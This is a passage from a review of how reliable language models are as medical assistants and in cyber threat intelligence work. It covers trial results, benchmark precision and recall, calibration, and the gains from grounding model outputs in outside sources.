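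When GPT-4o was asked to check this answer, it rated every claim it found as true and missed the contradiction. A patient who read only the first half of the answer could have kept taking the drug for days. The patient's first message had mentioned only "acne capsules". When Ryan and colleagues asked two models what else they would need to know, GPT-4o asked for details of the medication, but OpenBioLLM-70B, a model built for medicine, did not.

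A much larger study suggests that this kind of failure is common. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios and had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

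Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no different from the control group.

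Correct answers were lost at several points in the conversations. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of them, so some of the loss happened before the model had made a useful suggestion. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, users left important information out of their first message, and only seven of those users supplied more symptoms later. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

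In one case, two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A leaflet on migraine might well support the second answer, so a citation would have made it more convincing but no safer.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms more fully. The three models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Higher scores on medical exams would be weak evidence of that, because Bean and colleagues found that exam scores hardly predicted how well people did when using a model. They also found that simulated patients did better than real participants.

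The larger losses in this trial came from missing information and from users who couldn't tell which suggestion mattered, so hallucination doesn't seem to be the main problem for patients. A doctor who looks up a dose usually knows what to ask. But an unsupported detail can do more damage in professional use, because someone writing a review may copy it into a document that thousands of others rely on. A hospital should test a patient chatbot with patients, including some who leave out half their symptoms, and should start testing a reference tool for doctors by opening the links it cites.

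## Threat intelligence

Cyber threat intelligence is information about attacks on computer systems that helps other organisations defend themselves. After an attack, a security firm may publish a report on what happened, and analysts elsewhere extract four kinds of claim from it:

- indicators of compromise, such as the internet address of a server the attackers used, or a file's hash (a fingerprint that software computes from its contents)
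- techniques, coded according to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains
- vulnerability numbers, such as CVE-2021-44228, which identify flaws in particular software
- a judgement naming the attacker.

Defenders load the indicators into firewalls and other tools, which often block a listed address without anyone reviewing it. They search their own networks for signs of the techniques and use the vulnerability numbers to decide what to fix first.

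Threat intelligence work is slow. Analysts surveyed for *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) typically needed several hours per incident. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 people in five organisations who produce and share threat intelligence. Most of their work was manual. They considered these tasks good candidates for automation, but only three of them used language models.

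### A report and its summary

Suppose a security firm publishes the report below. The IP addresses in the report are reserved for documentation, so they belong to no real server.

> The attackers emailed the accounts staff a spreadsheet with a malicious macro. The macro downloaded a program from 192.0.2.44. The program contacted 198.51.100.23 every ten minutes for instructions. The attackers then used CVE-2021-44228 to take over a database server. Some of the code resembles the tools of a group we call Copper Finch, but other groups have copies, and we cannot say who was responsible.

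A language model summarises it in five lines, citing the report for each:

| Line of the summary | "According to the report, ..." |
|---|---|
| The attackers emailed a malicious attachment (T1566.001). | Pass, if the system also cites ATT&CK for the code |
| The macro downloaded a program from 192.0.2.44. | Pass |
| The program took instructions from 198.51.100.32. | Fail: the report has .23, not .32 |
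| The attackers exploited CVE-2021-44228. | Pass |
| Copper Finch carried out the attack. | Fail: the report mentions a resemblance and names nobody |

A firewall that blocks the invented address 198.51.100.32 instead of 198.51.100.23 may cut off a harmless server, perhaps one belonging to the company's payroll supplier, while infected computers keep contacting the real address. An analyst who searches the network's records for the invented address will find nothing and may conclude that the attackers never got in.

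Dropping the hedge does damage more slowly. If Copper Finch usually steals documents, defenders may guard their files and overlook signs of ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. Another firm may then cite the summary, with no mention of the original doubt, as evidence that Copper Finch is targeting its industry.

A simple program could catch the wrong address by searching the report for every address in the summary. The same search would accept the last line, because the name "Copper Finch" appears in the report.

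### Tests on analysts' own work

Chen and colleagues built CyberThreat-Eval from the daily work of analysts at a large technology company, evidently Microsoft, where most of the researchers work. The benchmark tests a model on three stages of that work. The model first sorts 488 articles into those worth pursuing and those to reject. For 55 incidents, it then searches the web for pages that add information. Finally, it drafts parts of a report, including indicators, techniques, a profile of the attacker and an account of the root cause. The answer key contains 1,310 indicators and 1,565 technique labels.

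The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra training on security data. In the table, precision is the share of a model's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it found. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o's instructions until it agreed with experts more than 95% of the time, then used it to score the written passages, including its own, from 1 to 5.

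| Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, extra training | GPT-4o mini, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators, precision | 82% | 85% | 88% | 69% |
| Techniques, precision | 28% | 35% | 24% | 18% |
| Techniques, recall | 23% | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Root cause, accuracy | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Attacker profile, accuracy | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The last row may be unreliable. The two middle models' scores for attacker profiles are within 0.001 of each other on all six criteria, which looks like a copying error. The results also omit recall for indicators, so a model that extracted only the easy ones would look good.

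One "invented" indicator was a real string from the article. The model presented a commit ID, which identifies a version of a program's source code, as the hash of a malicious file. Commit IDs look exactly like one common type of file hash. Searching the article for the string wouldn't have caught this error, because the string was there. In another example, the model gave the technique code T1556.004 the name "Bypass User Account Control". Looking up the code in ATT&CK would have exposed this mistake, because it refers to tampering with how network devices check passwords.

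About seven in ten of the techniques GPT-4o assigned were not on the analysts' list. Some of these may be disagreements over labels. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) cites an earlier survey which found that many ATT&CK techniques differ only in the attacker's intent, so a single sentence is often not enough to tell them apart.

Models also kept too many articles at the sorting stage. The figures for GPT-4o imply that 99 articles deserved follow-up. Given a short description of each incident, GPT-4o kept 98 of these and about 175 others. Given the full articles, it kept all 99 and about 227 others.

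Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's own knowledge isn't enough to verify technical details, which are specific and change quickly. They want systems to check these details against outside databases such as VirusTotal, which collects many antivirus companies' verdicts on files and addresses.

### Longer reports and newer models

Earlier studies had reported precision of nearly 90% for extracting threat intelligence, but mostly from single sentences or short paragraphs. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used 350 real reports with an average length of 3,009 words. Such reports often mention other groups, or methods that the same group used elsewhere, and a model can mistake these for part of the attack in question. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2:

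| Extracted from the report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Group and start date of the campaign | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerability numbers | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| How the attackers got in | 53–68% | 74–83% |

Adding examples to the instructions or giving the models extra training had mixed results. Extra training lowered GPT-4o's precision on group names from 87% to 68% but raised Gemini's precision on how the attackers got in from 68% to 89%.

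The models did much better with the report in view. Given only a group's name and description, they recalled at most 17% of the vulnerabilities it had exploited. Although this task differs in covering all of a group's campaigns, the models' memory clearly cannot replace a report here.

Mezzi and colleagues also repeated each task ten times with identical inputs. They call the models inconsistent, but the scores varied very little, with the widest interval being 0.02 for extraction and 0.06 for answers from memory. However, answers can change even when scores don't. A model that misses one vulnerability on the first run and a different one on the second gets the same recall both times, but a company relying on it would repair different software.

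To test confidence, they compared the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to its answers with how often those answers were right. If the answers are sorted into groups by confidence, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

where *n* is the number of answers and *n_b* is the number in group *b*. Zero is ideal. GPT-4o's error was 0.16 for group names and 0.28 for vulnerability numbers. With precision of 67% on the latter, a gap of 28 points is what one would expect from a model that was about 95% confident in nearly everything. An automatic system that accepted every answer above 90% confidence would then filter out almost nothing.

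Newer models have improved on some of this, but the tests differ too much to measure the improvement. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.75 for GPT-5 at extracting techniques. The F1 for o3-mini, calculated from the figures in CyberThreat-Eval, is 0.23. Much of that gap probably comes from the test material, since Meng and colleagues built part of their test from multiple-choice questions.

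Vasan and colleagues gave models a harder task, supplying raw evidence, such as records of what malicious programs did in a controlled environment, instead of published reports. Claude Opus 4.8 found 365 of 1,472 indicators and gave 105 false ones (78% precision). GPT-5.5 found 363 and gave 145 false ones (71% precision). The models separated malicious from normal activity better than fixed rules did, but both had recall of about 25%, so an analyst who relied on them would have missed about three quarters of the indicators.

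Long reports also remain a problem. Jin and Shin found that the strongest general models, including GPT-5.5, still accept plausible-sounding techniques that the report doesn't support.

### Which sources have authority

The CVE list is authoritative on which flaw a CVE number refers to, and ATT&CK is authoritative on what a technique code means. The best source on what happened in a particular incident is usually a report by a security firm that examined the victim's computers. Analysts still need to grade the firm and the individual claim separately, as they do with the Admiralty code.

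All of these sources lag behind events. Attackers can exploit a flaw before it has a number, and reputation databases have no data on a new server. If VirusTotal has nothing on an address, the address may be harmless, or attackers may have started using it that morning. A system that assumed the model had invented every indicator it couldn't find would discard the newest ones, which are often the most valuable.

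Firms also revise their judgements. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. A model tested by Meng and colleagues attributed the attack to a group called Silence because of a downloader called Truebot, although later evidence pointed to Cl0p. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, the patches solved the problem according to some advisories, but according to others the attackers' hidden access could survive them. A model could cite a source for either claim, and an administrator who saw only the first might stop looking for intruders.

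According to Jin and Shin, firms used at least four names for the activity behind the SolarWinds attack: UNC2452, NOBELIUM, Dark Halo and SolarStorm. A summary that uses NOBELIUM and cites a report on UNC2452 should also cite a source that connects the two names, such as a table of equivalent names. That table needs a reliable source too, because a wrong entry would merge two groups in every summary that relies on it.

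### What grounding gained

Chen and colleagues added outside databases and feedback from analysts to the same four models. Precision on indicators rose by 1.9 to 5.3 percentage points. They report a gain of 26 points in their text, but their table doesn't support that figure, which may be a misprint for GPT-4o's 2.6. GPT-4o also took about four times as long to extract indicators. Precision on techniques rose by 1 to 7 points, while recall fell slightly.

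Retrieval can also narrow the choice of techniques. The system in *Hierarchical Retrieval Augmented Generation for Adversarial Technique Annotation in Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) first picks the attacker's likely goals from ATT&CK's broad categories, then retrieves only techniques that serve them. This removed 77.5% of the candidates before the model made its choice, and F1 improved by 3.8% over the previous best method.

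Meng and colleagues sorted the models' failures by cause and then changed how retrieval worked. They put newer and better-confirmed evidence first, for example, and grouped conflicting reports by source instead of mixing them together. These are the failure rates for general-purpose models:

| Cause of failure | Before | With better retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Old evidence contradicts new | 17.5% | 4.3% |
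| Reports conflict | 25.4% | 6.8% |
| The threat is unlike earlier ones | 22.3% | 19.6% |

Better retrieval prevented most failures when the right evidence existed and the model needed help sorting it. It prevented few failures involving new kinds of attack, where there was less evidence to retrieve.

Other researchers check whether a report is credible before anyone relies on it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *KGV*, use a knowledge graph, a network of linked pieces of information. Most such graphs link people, groups and objects, but theirs links whole paragraphs from reports that the researchers consider reliable. It works like this:

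1. A language model extracts the main points of a new report, including who attacked, how and when.
2. It splits them into small claims, so that evidence of phishing can't count as support for a broader claim about deception.
3. It retrieves related facts from the graph.
4. It compares each claim with these facts and judges whether the claim is true.

On a set of 200 reports, F1 was 0.918 without the graph and 0.981 with it. The test was fairly easy, because a language model had written the false reports and people had then edited them. Each report also came with four others about the same group, which the researchers had checked, so a report that disagreed with those four was likely to be false. In the MOVEit case, the early reports might have filled the graph, and the system could then have rejected the later, correct one.

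Jin and Shin look for evidence in the report itself. In their system, several models with different specialist roles each propose techniques. If all of them propose the same technique, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the models use the report to argue for and against each proposed technique, and a formula combines the strengths of these arguments into a decision. When they added misleading claims or passages from unrelated reports, or reworded the evidence, the system lost about half as much precision as the strongest general models. Accepting unanimous proposals without this debate is a weak point, because models that share a misconception can all propose the same wrong technique.

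### What a lookup can settle

The gains from grounding depend on how much of a claim someone can look up:

| Claim | What a lookup can settle | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Address or file hash | Whether the exact string is in the report | Whether it belonged to the attackers |
| Vulnerability number | Which flaw it refers to | Whether the attackers used that flaw here |
| Technique | What the code means | Whether the behaviour fits the definition |
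| Name of the attacker | Whom a given firm blamed | Whether the firm was right |

Mezzi and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because models did better on attackers' names than on vulnerability numbers, but they only had to report whom the document was about, which is close to a lookup. Outside information also improved the attacker profiles in CyberThreat-Eval a lot, raising GPT-4o's accuracy score from 1.5 to 2.7, but these profiles describe groups that someone has already identified. Neither result shows that a model can work out who carried out an attack.

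Identifying the group behind an attack is much harder than citing a report about it, partly because attackers plant false evidence. In 2018, the group Sandworm made its Olympic Destroyer malware resemble the work of another group, Lazarus. A summary that accurately cited a report of the resemblance could still lead readers to the wrong group. In tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5 linked activity to known attackers with 89% accuracy, but its F1 score for detecting such false flags was only 0.68.

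A system should check the exact string of an indicator and show the sentence it came from. For the attacker's name, it should state who made the judgement, when, and how sure they were. "In March, the firm noted a resemblance to Copper Finch but did not name an attacker" would pass the "according to" test and remain accurate if the firm later blamed someone else.

### When the output is an action

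Some systems also recommend what to do during an attack, such as disconnecting a server. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, call an action hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected time to recovery. This definition includes a patch for a flaw that doesn't exist, as well as a real, well-documented step that is useless in the current case.

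Their model proposes three actions and predicts how much work would remain after each. If *Tᵢ* is the prediction for action *i* and *T̄* is the average, the consistency of *N* actions is

$$\lambda = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,(T_i-\bar{T})^2\right)$$

The researchers set *β* to 0.9, so the system abstains if *λ* is 0.9 or lower. Predictions of 5, 5 and 5 steps give a consistency of 1. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 give about 0.82, so even this small disagreement makes the system abstain and seek feedback, for instance by trying the action on a virtual copy of the network.

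They chose the cut-off using 100 known hallucinated actions, with the same statistical method that Goo and colleagues used for citations. The cut-off should stop at least 95% of similar hallucinated actions. Across 25 incidents, the probability of a hallucinated action was 0.02 with abstention and 0.06 without it. About half of the requests for feedback were unnecessary, which seems acceptable when the alternative is shutting down the wrong server.

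The check relies on agreement between predictions, and no source has to support the action. If the model makes the same mistake in all three predictions, consistency will be high and the system will go ahead.

### Thin evidence of harm

An address invented by a model could lead a defender to block a server, but none of these studies followed a real case from start to finish. They graded the models' output but didn't examine what defenders did with it. The small survey by Vasan and colleagues suggests that few analysts use language models for this work, so there may have been few chances for harm so far. Victims may also not disclose such mistakes, or never learn that a bad indicator came from a model.

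The nearest documented cases come from outside threat reports. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) describes two cases in which attackers registered web addresses that language models had invented, one resembling a postal service's address and the other a bank's. The risk in these cases is to people who follow a chatbot's links. Paganini's *AI Hallucination Nearly Triggered a US-China Military Confrontation* (2026) reports that an AI-generated intelligence report falsely identified weapons on a Chinese ship and nearly led to an American military operation. Such an operation would be far worse than a blocked server, but the case concerns military intelligence, where the sources and checks are different.

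Security teams could collect better evidence with fairly little effort by recording which blocked addresses came from a model's output, how often someone had to unblock one, and which indicators in the original reports the model had missed.
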